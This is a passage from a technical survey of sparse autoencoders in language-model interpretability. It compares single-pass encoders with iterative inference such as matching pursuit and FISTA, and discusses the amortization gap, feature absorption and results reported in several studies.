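*Stop Probing, Start Coding* compares both figures with a typical transformer width of 4,096, which is well above the smaller and far below the larger. However, Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound for feature values only when the error ε is above √5·k^1.5/√m. That threshold is about 2.2 in this example, larger than any feature value can be, so the theorem does not yield the 20,000 figure for any useful error. With 20 active features, the smallest permitted ε is 0.2, and the same formulas give about 216 and 1,445 dimensions, both well below 4,096. Whether a layer is wide enough for linear reading therefore depends heavily on how many features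 are active at once.

### Thresholding with a known dictionary

Researchers in sparse coding call the single-pass encoder with tied weights the thresholding algorithm. It has its own guarantees, but they are weaker than those for basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit because they depend on the ratio between the smallest and largest coefficients (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016, *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*).

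The basic bound follows from the same estimates as the one for orthogonal matching pursuit. Let c_min and c_max be the smallest and largest absolute values among the k non-zero coefficients. The dot product of the input with an atom in the code is at least c_min − μ(k − 1)c_max in absolute value, and with an atom outside the code it is at most μk·c_max. A threshold can separate the two groups if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to

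k < ½(1 + (1/μ)·(c_min/c_max))

When all coefficients are equal in size, this bound equals the one for the iterative methods, (1 + 1/μ)/2. Orthogonal matching pursuit has that bound for any coefficients because it only has to identify the largest remaining coefficient at each step. Thresholding has to identify all of them in a single step, including the smallest.

With μ = 0.1 and a ratio of 0.2, the right-hand side is ½(1 + 2) = 1.5, so the guarantee for thresholding covers only codes with one non-zero entry. The iterative methods are guaranteed to succeed with up to five. The thresholding guarantee covers two non-zero entries only if the smaller is more than 0.3 times the larger. For three entries, the ratio of smallest to largest must be above 0.5, and for five it must be above 0.9.

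The requirement is stricter for a ReLU encoder because its bias is the same for every input. Its threshold must lie below the response to the weakest feature in any input and above the interference from the strongest features in any other. TopK compares pre-activations within one input, so only the ratio of the weakest to the strongest feature in that input matters, provided k is correct. Even when the support is correct, each activation includes interference of up to μ(k − 1)c_max from the other active atoms. Papyan and colleagues note that a least-squares fit on the selected atoms can remove this error, but a standard encoder lacks this step.

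Papyan and colleagues apply thresholding to whole networks. If an image arises from several layers of sparse codes, each with its own dictionary, running the thresholding algorithm layer by layer is the same computation as the forward pass of a convolutional network. The guarantees therefore cover the network's hidden activations, which makes this one of the few sparse-coding results that apply directly to ReLU layers. But the guarantees require the network's weights to be the dictionaries that generated the data. Papyan and colleagues take such weights as given and do not prove that training on a task produces them. They also consider thresholding the scheme's weak point and propose replacing it with basis pursuit at every layer.

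The bound assumes tied weights, so a trained encoder can do better. Garg and colleagues construct features whose atoms all have cosine similarities of about 0.9 with one another, for which the bound applies only when a single entry is non-zero. Each atom is the sum of its own direction and three times a direction shared by all the atoms. Its probe is the sum of the same individual direction and three times a different direction, shared by all the probes. All of these directions are nearly orthogonal, so the atoms' shared direction has almost no effect on the probes' readings, and in enough dimensions every reading is accurate to within ε. Each atom has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with its probe. High coherence among an autoencoder's decoder directions is therefore not enough to show that its encoder fails.

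### Most codes instead of all codes

Worst-case bounds assume that all interference adds up in the same direction. If the active features are a random selection, most of the interference cancels, and the total grows with the square root of the number of active features, k, instead of with k itself. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) uses this to prove that thresholding finds the whole support with high probability, and comments that "one does not need iterative pursuit algorithms in this case". The proof assumes that the support is random, the non-zero coefficients have a minimum size, the dictionary is incoherent, and the encoder's weights are close to the true atoms. Under these assumptions, k can be as large as a constant times n/log n, where n is the number of dimensions, compared with about √n under worst-case coherence bounds.

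*Two are better than one* (2011) describes a result by Bajwa and colleagues for one-step thresholding that holds for most supports and any non-zero coefficients, which need not be random. The result relies on both the average and the largest overlap between atoms.

A rough calculation for the earlier example of a million features with 100 active assumes that the atoms are random directions in 4,096 dimensions and that every active feature has strength one. The interference at any unit is then approximately normal, with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. With a threshold of 0.7, a tied encoder would miss about three of the 100 active features and wrongly activate about four of the inactive ones. In 10,000 dimensions, half the width that the worst-case formula gives, an encoder with a threshold of 0.5 would make less than one error per input on average. But these results depend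 on equal strengths. In 4,096 dimensions, an encoder with a threshold of 0.7 would miss a feature of strength 0.5 about nine times in ten. Related features that overlap and tend to occur together would also cause more errors, because their interference would not cancel.

O'Neill and colleagues discuss two results on autoencoders that learn their weights (Rangamani et al., 2018; Nguyen et al., 2019) because the results might seem to contradict the impossibility theorem. Both assume that the codes come from a random distribution, and results of this kind typically also assume that the encoder starts close enough to the true dictionary. Under these assumptions, training preserves or improves the recovery of typical codes.

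These positive results are consistent with the impossibility theorems because a few bad inputs are enough to prove that an encoder cannot handle every code. One such input combines k features that all disturb the same unit in the same direction, and k features chosen at random from a million will almost never be those. The positive results allow such rare failures, and some also accept approximate values as long as the support is correct. Whether real activations resemble the random codes in these proofs has to be tested empirically. The assumption about the starting point is harder to satisfy, because someone training a sparse autoencoder on a language model does not know the true dictionary and so cannot start near it.

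### The weights that training prefers

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask which weights minimize the reconstruction loss, without assuming a starting point. They study an autoencoder with tied weights, no bias and no sparsity penalty. The true atoms are either orthogonal or arranged in geometric patterns like those in "Toy Models of Superposition", such as opposite pairs and regular polygons. They conclude that the true atoms are an optimal choice of encoder weights, but the resulting activations match the true features only when features are so sparse that they almost always occur one at a time, and otherwise features shrink or vanish.

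One of their examples has three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each pair of atoms has a dot product of −0.5, so the pre-activations are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The encoder outputs (0.3, 0, 0), losing two of the three features. Only part of this error comes from the encoder. The three atoms sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the input unchanged. Sparse coding with a very small penalty would therefore return about (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the input almost exactly. It recovers the second feature, which the single pass loses, but no method could recover the third from this input alone.

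In another example, two opposite atoms are active with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The input contains only their difference, so the encoder returns 0.2 and 0, as sparse coding would. This is a limit of the representation itself, so iterative inference would not help.

The claims about optimal weights also need a restriction. Cui and colleagues state that the true atoms remain optimal when the autoencoder has more units than there are features, and that they are the only optimum when the numbers are equal and features are extremely sparse. The copying network that Tang and colleagues described, which has two units per dimension, is a counterexample to both claims. When the three-atom example is given a fourth unit, the copying network reconstructs every input perfectly, while the true atoms leave an error. The uniqueness claim fails when the true atoms are the positive and negative directions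 of two axes. Rotating all four encoder directions by 45 degrees still gives perfect reconstruction, but no unit matches a true feature. A sparsity penalty would exclude this solution, as it would the copying network.

### Stable dictionaries and stable codes

Researchers can check whether two training runs agree even without access to the true features. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as the requirement that two autoencoders trained separately on unlimited data have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This is weaker than finding the true features, because two runs can agree on a wrong answer, but if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

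Their impossibility theorem from the previous section shows that two encoders can share a dictionary and still produce different codes. With the dictionary they construct, for every continuous encoder there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs.

Their positive theorem adds conditions that exclude such alternatives. The main one, the approximate restricted isometry property, concerns the atoms that are active on either of two randomly chosen inputs. Any code that uses only those atoms must have roughly the same squared length as its reconstruction, with a relative error of at most δ. The theorem also requires atoms to occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, and both autoencoders to have a low reconstruction error on almost all inputs. The two dictionaries and the two sets of codes then nearly match, and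 the remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The simplest case is one dictionary with two codes, z and z′, for the same input. If both reconstructions lie within a distance r of the input, they lie within 2r of each other. If the dictionary roughly preserves the length of z − z′, then

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2r/√(1 − δ)

For an input of length one, with r = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the codes can differ by at most 0.28. The TopK autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained on a small language model had a mean squared error of 0.166 on inputs of length one, which corresponds to r of about 0.41. With that r, the bound is 0.82 even if δ = 0, so two codes of length one could still differ substantially.

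The theorem does not restrict how the encoder computes its codes, so it can apply to a single-pass encoder. But the bound is tight only when the reconstruction error is small, and the rank argument implies a limit on how small a single-pass encoder can make that error on every combination of overlapping features. Nelson and colleagues say that the encoder must be expressive enough to reach a low error, so they also test one with several steps.

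## Replacing a trained encoder with iterative inference

The theorems show that a single-pass encoder must fail on some inputs, but not how large its errors are in a trained autoencoder. To measure those errors, researchers keep the autoencoder's decoder and replace its encoder with an iterative algorithm that computes each code. This is usually called inference-time optimization.

### Code error and dictionary error

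For one input x and a fixed dictionary D, the amortization gap is

gap(x) = E(e(x)) − min over a of E(a)

where e(x) is the encoder's output and E(a) = ½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ is the sparse-coding objective. Mencattini and colleagues note that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation vector.

In the four-atom example with λ = 0.1, the tied ReLU encoder returns (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.5) for the input (1, 0.3, 0), which gives an objective of 0.265. The lasso code (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0) lowers the objective to 0.12. The false activation of d4 accounts for the entire difference of 0.145.

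The gap measures code error, or how far a code falls short of the best one for the dictionary in use. Dictionary error is the difference between the learned atoms and the atoms that generated the data, and better inference does not remove it. Suppose training had replaced d1 with an atom that points along the input, (0.96, 0.29, 0). The lasso then gives this atom a coefficient of 0.94 and every other atom zero. This code has a gap of zero and an objective of 0.099, lower than the true dictionary's minimum of 0.12, but it contains one feature where the input has two.

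Tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true feature with one learned feature and averages the absolute correlations between their values across inputs. A score of 1 means the codes are right up to order, sign and scale. A low score can come from wrong atoms or from poor inference of the coefficients, so researchers also compare the learned atoms with the true ones directly.

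A comparison isolates the effect of inference only if both methods use the same fixed dictionary. If each method learns its own, the one with the better score may have better codes, better atoms or both. Vafaii and colleagues describe inference and dictionary learning as coupled, because the codes inferred during training shape the updates to the dictionary. A fair comparison also keeps the number of active atoms the same, since a code with more atoms can usually reconstruct its input better. If the encoder cannot produce negative coefficients, iterative inference should not be allowed to use them either.

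### DeepMind's test in 2024

In April 2024, Conmy, Nanda, Lewis Smith and other researchers at Google DeepMind published a collection of notes on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In one note, Smith replaced the encoders of SAEs trained on a one-layer language model with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. It works like matching pursuit, but after each selection it takes a gradient step on the coefficients of all atoms selected so far and sets any negative coefficients to zero. This approximates the least-squares refit of orthogonal matching pursuit but needs only matrix multiplications, which run fast on GPUs and similar chips.

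Smith inserted the reconstructions into the language model and measured the "loss recovered", which is 100 percent if the model predicts text as well as it does with the original activations and zero if it predicts no better than it does with the activations set to zero. For the same number of active features, gradient pursuit recovered significantly more of the loss than the encoders did. Gradient pursuit performed very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so the result depended on the learned atoms.

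At least part of gradient pursuit's advantage came from choosing different features, not just from correcting the encoders' shrinkage. A reader of the notes had suggested that the gain came from adjusting weak activations rather than from recognizing features better. The DeepMind team replied that they had tried two controls. In one, the encoder chose the features and an optimizer refitted only their coefficients. In the other, they learned a correction to the scale of the activations. Gradient pursuit consistently outperformed both.

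Smith compared the values that the encoder and gradient pursuit gave to one interpretable feature in an SAE with about 40 active features per input. The values were highly correlated when the feature was strongly present and barely correlated when it was weak. A manual check of a few features showed no obvious difference in interpretability between the two methods, but it was not a systematic blind comparison.

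*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an early version of the paper on gated encoders, repeated the test. Gradient pursuit improved on the gated encoder by much less than on the standard one. Correcting the standard encoder's scale and thresholds, with all its directions frozen, did not account for this difference. Gated encoders also use a single pass, so part of the gap in the earlier SAEs must have come from how those SAEs were built and trained rather than from the limits of a single pass.

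The swap also let the researchers compare dictionaries separately from their encoders. The best standard dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active features per input, even when gradient pursuit was limited to far fewer. For a target of 10 atoms, a dictionary trained with about 100 active features did better than one trained with about 10. But these counts may be misleading, because they include tiny activations, which are often numerous in standard SAEs and contribute little to the reconstruction. These activations also put the encoder at a disadvantage when the comparison fixes the number of active features.

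Gains on larger models were small. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied gradient pursuit to SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAEs came from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model and had about 60 active features per input. With the same number of active features, gradient pursuit reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent. The paper divides the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the original activations and a nonlinear remainder. Better inference with these dictionaries hardly changed the nonlinear remainder.

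These figures are lower bounds on the gap, because gradient pursuit may miss the best code. The measured gap also depends on which algorithm replaces the encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies autoencoders in which each unit reads only a few input dimensions. With seven dimensions per unit, it compares the encoder with a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that selects all its atoms at once, which leaves out competition between successive selections. The two methods' supports overlapped by about 82 percent. Matching pursuit lowered the relative error by 0.024, which the paper attributes to refitting the coefficients. For an ordinary dense SAE, the full sequential algorithm was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

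### Synthetic data with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so none of these tests could show whether the new codes were more correct. O'Neill and colleagues used synthetic data for this purpose. Their main experiments had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active in each input and strengths drawn from a normal distribution. They compared four methods:

- a standard SAE with a single-pass encoder;
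- an autoencoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) as its encoder, which adds a hidden layer;
- sparse coding, with codes found by gradient descent;
- the SAE's dictionary with inference-time optimization.

The first experiment trained encoders to predict the true codes, which required no dictionary, so it could include only the SAE encoder and the MLPs. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. Both had the same correct targets and training data, so the encoder's form accounts for the difference. MLPs of every width overtook the SAE encoder after about the same total computation.

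In the second experiment, the true dictionary was fixed and the encoders learned to reconstruct the inputs with it. The MLPs' MCC was nearly 10 percent higher than the single-pass encoder's, and inference-time optimization, starting from the SAE's codes, scored highest, at about 0.75. This is the study's cleanest measurement of code error, but some of the optimizer's advantage may come from its L1 penalty. As O'Neill and colleagues write the objectives, the encoders had no such penalty and minimized only reconstruction error.

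The third experiment gave the methods neither the codes nor the dictionary, as in real applications. They were trained on 1,024 inputs and tested on another 1,024. Inference-time optimization, which used the SAE's dictionary, now gave roughly the same MCC as the SAE's encoder. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, scored over 10 percent higher on the codes. Sparse coding and the MLPs both scored about 10 percent higher than the SAE on the dictionary.

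| Experiment | What was given | Methods compared | Best codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known codes | True codes as targets | SAE encoder, MLPs | MLPs |
| Known dictionary | True atoms | SAE encoder, MLPs, inference-time optimization | Inference-time optimization |
| Fully unsupervised | Inputs only | All four | Sparse coding |

The second and third experiments used the same kind of optimizer on the same kind of data. The optimizer improved the codes when given the true atoms but made little difference when given the SAE's atoms.

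Sparse coding also outperformed the SAE in nearly all the other settings O'Neill and colleagues tried, which varied the numbers of features, dimensions and active features. Its advantage was larger where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. When they made some features much more common than others, which is more realistic, the unsupervised scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 and sparse coding's advantage shrank.

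A larger run had 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 active and 500,000 training inputs. The difference between the single-pass encoder and the MLPs was slightly larger than before, which supports the claim that single-pass encoders are too simple at larger scales. But this run repeated only the known-codes experiment and included no iterative method, so it does not show that inference-time optimization would help at that scale.

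### GPT-2 features

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three models on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Each had 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions and was trained on 406 million tokens of text. One used a single-pass encoder, another used a two-layer encoder, and the third used the locally competitive algorithm with 100 inference steps per batch.

To score interpretability, the researchers showed GPT-4o examples of text that strongly activated a feature and asked it for an explanation. A second instance of GPT-4o then used the explanation to judge which new examples would activate the feature. For 500 random features from each model, the researchers computed the F1 score of these judgments, which combines precision and recall.

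| Inference | Normalized reconstruction error | Active features per token | Features that never activate | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| Two-layer encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | 18.6 | None | About 0.6 |

The two-layer encoder was better than the single-pass one on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, though it had twice the share of unused features. O'Neill and colleagues say the reason for its high F1 score still needs investigation. The iterative model's scores are harder to interpret. Its codes contained no exact zeros, so the count of 18.6 depends on ignoring values below 0.00001. It used about half as many features as the SAE, which would by itself make reconstruction harder.

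O'Neill and colleagues warn that they had not optimized their iterative method for this scale and that its lower score probably reflects poor training. Their basic gradient-based version of sparse coding also did worse than LARS, an established lasso solver, in their synthetic experiments. They say a stronger algorithm, such as matching pursuit, might have improved inference-time optimization. The tie at 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that iterative inference has no benefit for interpretability. Each model also learned its own dictionary, so the comparison does not measure the amortization gap. Because the test used only strongly activating examples, it would miss many of the weak activations on which Smith found that the encoder and gradient pursuit disagreed.

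### New combinations of familiar features

An encoder may work well on inputs like its training data and fail on new combinations of the same features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, by Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, tests this by withholding some combinations from training.

A small case shows why this could matter. Take three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the first with length 2 and the others with length 1. All strengths lie between 0 and 1. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A linear classifier can learn perfectly whether feature 1 is above one half, by placing its boundary parallel to atom 2. When feature 3 accompanies feature 1, however, it pushes the input back across that boundary, and the classifier responds only if

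z₁ > ½ + z₃/2

where z₁ and z₃ are the strengths of the two features. If both are uniformly distributed, the classifier is right on only 75 percent of the new combinations. A ReLU unit has a flat boundary too, so it can make the same mistake. Sparse inference with the true atoms doesn't depend on which combinations occurred in training.

The main experiments used random atoms and between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 active. During training, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list, and at test time only with features from the second half. The researchers compared several ways of computing the codes, always using FISTA, the accelerated form of iterative soft thresholding, as the iterative method.

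| How the code was computed | Dictionary | Typical MCC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | Learned by the SAE | About 0.15–0.4 |
| FISTA, starting from zero | Same, frozen | About the same |
| FISTA, starting from the encoder's code | Same, frozen | About the same |
| FISTA | Learned by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates | About 0.75–0.95, falling to about 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| FISTA | True atoms (the "oracle") | At least 0.95 or at least 0.83, depending on the passage |

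The two oracle figures may describe different tests. The higher one appears with results on familiar combinations, while the lower one appears in the conclusion, where the paper discusses new combinations. In both passages, the oracle predicted whether feature 1 was above one half with about 97 percent accuracy on new combinations. Even the lower figure, an MCC of 0.83, is far above the typical SAE result, so the inputs contained enough information to recover most of the features.

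Starting FISTA from the encoder's code could not have changed the final result much. The lasso is convex, so FISTA reaches the same solution from either starting point given enough steps, and 100 were enough here. The encoder's code helped modestly only when FISTA ran for about ten steps or fewer, and mainly for TopK.

The researchers conclude that the learned dictionary, not the encoder, is the main limit. Direct comparisons between the learned atoms and the true ones support this. With 100 features, alternating dictionary learning reached an average cosine similarity above 0.9, while most SAEs scored lower. With 5,000 features, neither approach got above about 0.35. The atoms had the correct lengths throughout, so the errors were in their directions.

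More training data helped only the iterative method. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and the JumpReLU autoencoder got worse.

A more powerful encoder also failed on new combinations. In a version with three features in two dimensions, adding a hidden layer of 256 units made the autoencoder's codes nearly perfect on combinations seen in training. But the autoencoder assigned inputs from the withheld combination to combinations it had seen. O'Neill and colleagues tested their MLPs only on data like the training data, so their results do not show whether those encoders would also fail on new combinations.

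### How firm is the conclusion about dictionaries?

One weakness is that some of the SAEs were barely sparse. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activated about 90 percent of their units on each input, although only about 10 percent of the true features were present. These SAEs were trained with a penalty of 0.0001, compared with λ = 0.1 in FISTA. The researchers checked whether this mismatch mattered by varying λ in FISTA. At the best value, with 5,000 features, FISTA on the frozen dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoder and about 0.95 for the oracle. The swap therefore helped, but most of the shortfall remained. Because this check changed only the inference, it does not show whether SAEs trained with a stronger penalty would have learned better atoms.

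The paper also measures precision, the fraction of an encoder's active units that correspond to features actually present. With 5,000 features, precision was 0.009 for ReLU, 0.005 for JumpReLU and 0.03 for TopK. The paper treats these numbers as a measure of the encoder alone, but they also depend on the decoder, because the paper matches units to true features by comparing decoder atoms. With atoms this inaccurate, many of the matches have little meaning, and even a perfect encoder could score badly.

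TopK was an exception with 100 features, where its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports an MCC of about 0.87 for the TopK decoder on new combinations. Alternating dictionary learning also started from this score when it was initialized with the TopK dictionary, so the score seems to describe codes computed by FISTA. In the experiment on training data, the TopK encoder's own codes scored 0.35 to 0.45, also with 100 features. If the two experiments are comparable, replacing the encoder roughly doubled the score in the one case where the SAE had learned a good dictionary. Five rounds of further dictionary learning then raised the score to 0.94, which took about 50 rounds from a random start.

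### Probing real activations

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues also ran tests on language-model activations, where they could not compare codes with true features. They trained classifiers on the codes for eight text-classification datasets, on topics such as occupations, product reviews and programming languages. The iterative method learned its own dictionary, with 2,048 atoms for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B.

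| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, mean accuracy | Gemma-2-2B, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE codes (TopK for Gemma) | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, the iterative codes beat the TopK codes on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. The advantage over raw activations averaged less than 0.2 points on both models. Each method had three training runs, and the difference on Pythia is about as large as the variation between runs.

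All of these tests are in-distribution, because the training and test texts come from the same datasets. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. The results show that iterative inference is practical with dictionaries of this size, but not that it handles new combinations of real features better. They also do not isolate the effect of the inference method, because the iterative method and the SAE had different dictionaries.

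### When replacing the encoder helps

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. The language-model studies measured reconstruction, which is part of what the optimizer optimizes, so an effective optimizer should improve it with almost any dictionary. An improvement shows that the encoder's code was not the best available, but as the example with the altered atom showed, the new code may be no closer to the true features.

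How well inference recovers the true features depends on the dictionary. If a learned atom has a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true one, the best multiple of it leaves 37 percent of the feature's length unexplained. At 0.25, it leaves 97 percent, and other atoms must account for nearly the whole feature. Consistent with this, replacing the encoder helped with the true dictionary in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, and apparently with the good TopK dictionary. It made little difference with the SAE dictionary in their unsupervised experiment, and had at most a modest effect with the poor dictionaries in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*.

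For a language model, the quality of the dictionary is unknown. The small gains on Gemma Scope could mean that its encoders already produce codes close to the best ones for their dictionaries, or that gradient pursuit fails to find much better ones. Either way, the gains don't show that the atoms are right.

An SAE learns its dictionary atoms from the codes its encoder produces, so errors in those codes can lead to errors in the atoms. A flaw in the dictionary may therefore still be due to the encoder. Replacing the encoder after training cannot reveal this, because the dictionary is already fixed. Testing for it requires using iterative inference while the dictionary is being learned.

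## Using iterative inference while the dictionary is learned

A gradient step on an SAE's reconstruction error updates each decoder atom by the rule Olshausen and Field used, in proportion to the residual multiplied by the atom's weight in the code. The SAE computes that weight with an encoder instead of iterative inference.

In the four-atom example, an error in the code can move atoms that are already correct. Suppose the decoder holds the true atoms and the next input is (1, 0.3, 0), made from d1 and d2. Matching pursuit returns (1, 0.3, 0, 0), which leaves no residual, so no atom moves. The tied ReLU encoder returns (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.5), which leaves a residual of (−0.2, 0.1, −0.4). At a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves d1 from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.98, 0.01, −0.04). The error in the third dimension comes entirely from the false activation of d4, but d1 moves further than d4 because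 its activation is larger.

Other inputs push the atoms in other directions, and training changes the encoder as well. The atoms settle where the pushes cancel on average. If the codes are exact and there is no noise, the true dictionary is such a point, because it leaves no residual on any input. If the encoder makes systematic errors, the pushes generally cancel at a different dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues describe an SAE as gaining speed by restricting inference to the codes its encoder can produce. Training then finds a dictionary that suits those codes. A better search for codes helps little once the atoms are wrong, which is why replacing the encoder of a finished SAE made so little difference in the experiments of Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026).

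### Feature absorption

Some faults in learned dictionaries come from the objective, and better inference does not remove them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes one that arises when features form a hierarchy, as when a word being "snake" implies that it starts with S. An SAE may learn a unit that activates on nearly every word starting with S but not on "snake", because the unit for "snake" also encodes its first letter. Anyone who had labelled the first unit "starts with S" would wrongly conclude from its zero that "snake" does not start with S.

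Zhu and colleagues explain how SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for SAEs, measures absorption. A linear classifier learns to predict a word's first letter from the language model's activations, and a search finds the SAE unit that best matches each letter. SAEBench counts absorption when the classifier predicts the letter correctly, the main unit for that letter does not activate, and another unit accounts for at least 40 percent of the projection onto the classifier's direction.

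Sparse coding also favors this outcome, in which the activation is zero although the feature is present, so it may not be an encoder error. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors giving the directions of a parent feature and its child. The parent sometimes occurs alone, but the child occurs only with the parent. The table compares the true dictionary with one in which the child's atom has absorbed the parent.

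| Dictionary | Exact code for p | Exact code for p + c | L1 sum for p + c | Lasso objective for p + c, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.190 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 0.136 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the second needs only one active atom for p + c. *C²R* (2026) proves more generally that, for two units, when reconstruction is equally good, an L1 penalty or a TopK limit on each input favors absorption over the correct decomposition. Even an optimizer that found perfect codes would therefore learn the absorbed dictionary, and explaining away would then keep the parent's coefficient at zero whenever the child was present. To remedy this, *C²R* adds to the objective a penalty that makes codes consistent across inputs.

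### The price of a shared encoder

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, nevertheless put much of the blame on the encoder. They tracked absorption and three other faults during training: feature splitting, in which several units divide one concept between them; dead units, which never activate; and dense units, which activate on a large share of inputs. They found that stronger sparsity typically made several of these faults worse. They attribute this to amortized inference, because one shared encoder has to serve all inputs, while interpretability researchers care about getting each input right.

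Sun and colleagues tested the explanation by reducing the encoder's role. Their semi-amortized method refines the encoder's code for each input, and their non-amortized method does not use the encoder's code. Various indicators of the faults improved significantly, which they take as confirmation of the explanation.

The detailed results are more mixed, according to Vafaii and colleagues' summary. Refining the codes with iterative soft thresholding improved reconstruction but barely changed how well a BatchTopK SAE's features predicted concepts. Fully iterative inference made splitting worse for a TopK SAE on a Gemma model and increased the number of dead units for standard SAEs on a Pythia model. On Pythia-160M, both methods improved selectivity, meaning that changing the features for one concept disturbed other concepts less.

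These experiments changed inference on dictionaries that had already been trained with single-pass encoders. They measure how much the encoder worsens results after training, which may be less than the harm it does overall. Sun and colleagues also propose a trained alternative, LocA-SAE, which groups units by the angular variance of their inputs and gives each group its own encoder. It eliminated dead units on Gemma but scored below a standard SAE on the same concept-prediction test. LocA-SAE doesn't use iterative search, so its results don't show what happens when the dictionary learns from iteratively inferred coefficients.

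### Matching pursuit as the encoder

The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses iterative inference while learning its dictionary. Its encoder runs matching pursuit for a set number of steps using the decoder's atoms, and training adjusts those atoms to reduce the remaining error. The design suits hierarchies in which features at different levels are orthogonal but features at the same level may overlap, a structure the paper calls conditional orthogonality. After the encoder selects a parent feature and subtracts it, an orthogonal child remains in the residual at full strength and can be selected next.

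The synthetic test data had 20 concepts: 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. When concepts at the same level overlapped only slightly, ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE, whose training requires small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, separated the levels but introduced spurious negative overlaps between siblings. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the relations within each level. When the overlap was strong, it too got worse, and eventually preserved the hierarchy at the expense of those relations.

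The researchers then trained SAEs on four vision models, with 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. With a similar number of active atoms, matching pursuit explained more of the variance than single-pass encoders on all four. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, as in the experiment on handwritten digits, but the atoms active together on an input overlapped less.

It is harder to say which method learns better atoms. On CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space, standard SAEs learned units that responded almost only to images or almost only to text, while many of the matching-pursuit units responded to both. The researchers interpret these units as shared concepts, but a unit that combined an image feature with an unrelated text feature would score as equally balanced.

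### A test on a language model

David Chanin trained matching-pursuit SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in December 2025. Vafaii and colleagues, including Chanin, report that reconstruction improved, but the features predicted concepts less well than those of single-pass SAEs, and training took much longer.

The matching pursuit SAEs had about 32,000 units and were trained on layer 12 activations from 300 million tokens. Chanin compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels, about 85 and 265 active units per token. The matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction at both levels, but they scored worse than both alternatives on more than 140 classification datasets, whether the classifier could use one feature or 16. Training them took around 24 hours instead of two, because selecting each unit takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder.

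Absorption was much worse with matching pursuit than with the other SAEs, the reverse of the synthetic result. The Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the worst reconstruction. Chanin points out that absorption can improve reconstruction when the number of active units is limited, so a more powerful encoder may be better at exploiting it.

The two results may be compatible. A matching-pursuit SAE has no L1 penalty, only a limit on the number of selections. In a small synthetic hierarchy, that limit can be high enough to select both parent and child, so absorption has no benefit. A language model's activations probably contain more features than the limit allows, so absorbing a parent frees a selection for another feature and reduces the error. Real features also need not be conditionally orthogonal, as the synthetic ones were. The method's inventors cautioned that its assumption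 might not suit other structures and said they did not mean to propose a superior SAE. Chanin called the language-model test less than rigorous, but it is more relevant than the synthetic one for work with language models.

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, also use matching pursuit but avoid gradient training. Their dictionary consists of activation vectors from the language model, starting with the most frequent ones. They reconstruct each new vector from the existing dictionary and add it as a new atom if the squared error exceeds a threshold. This takes about 1 percent of the time and data that an SAE needs, so they could build dictionaries for a 405-billion-parameter model on a single consumer GPU.

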